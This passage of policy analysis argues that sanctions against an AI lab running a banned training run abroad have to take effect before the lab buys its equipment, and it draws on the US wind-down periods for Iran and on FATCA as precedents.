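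Sanctions would hurt a lab most while it was still buying equipment, which could take months or years. Once the chips were running, it could pay for electricity and salaries in the host country's currency and might need no foreign payments for weeks, long enough to finish a banned training run.

Timing therefore matters more than it did with Iran. In 2018 the United States gave companies 90 or 180 days to end their business there, and a similar grace period would let a lab stock up on spare parts. Members could instead write the penalties into their own laws before any lab moved, as Congress did with FATCA, so that the penalties would apply from the first forbidden sale.
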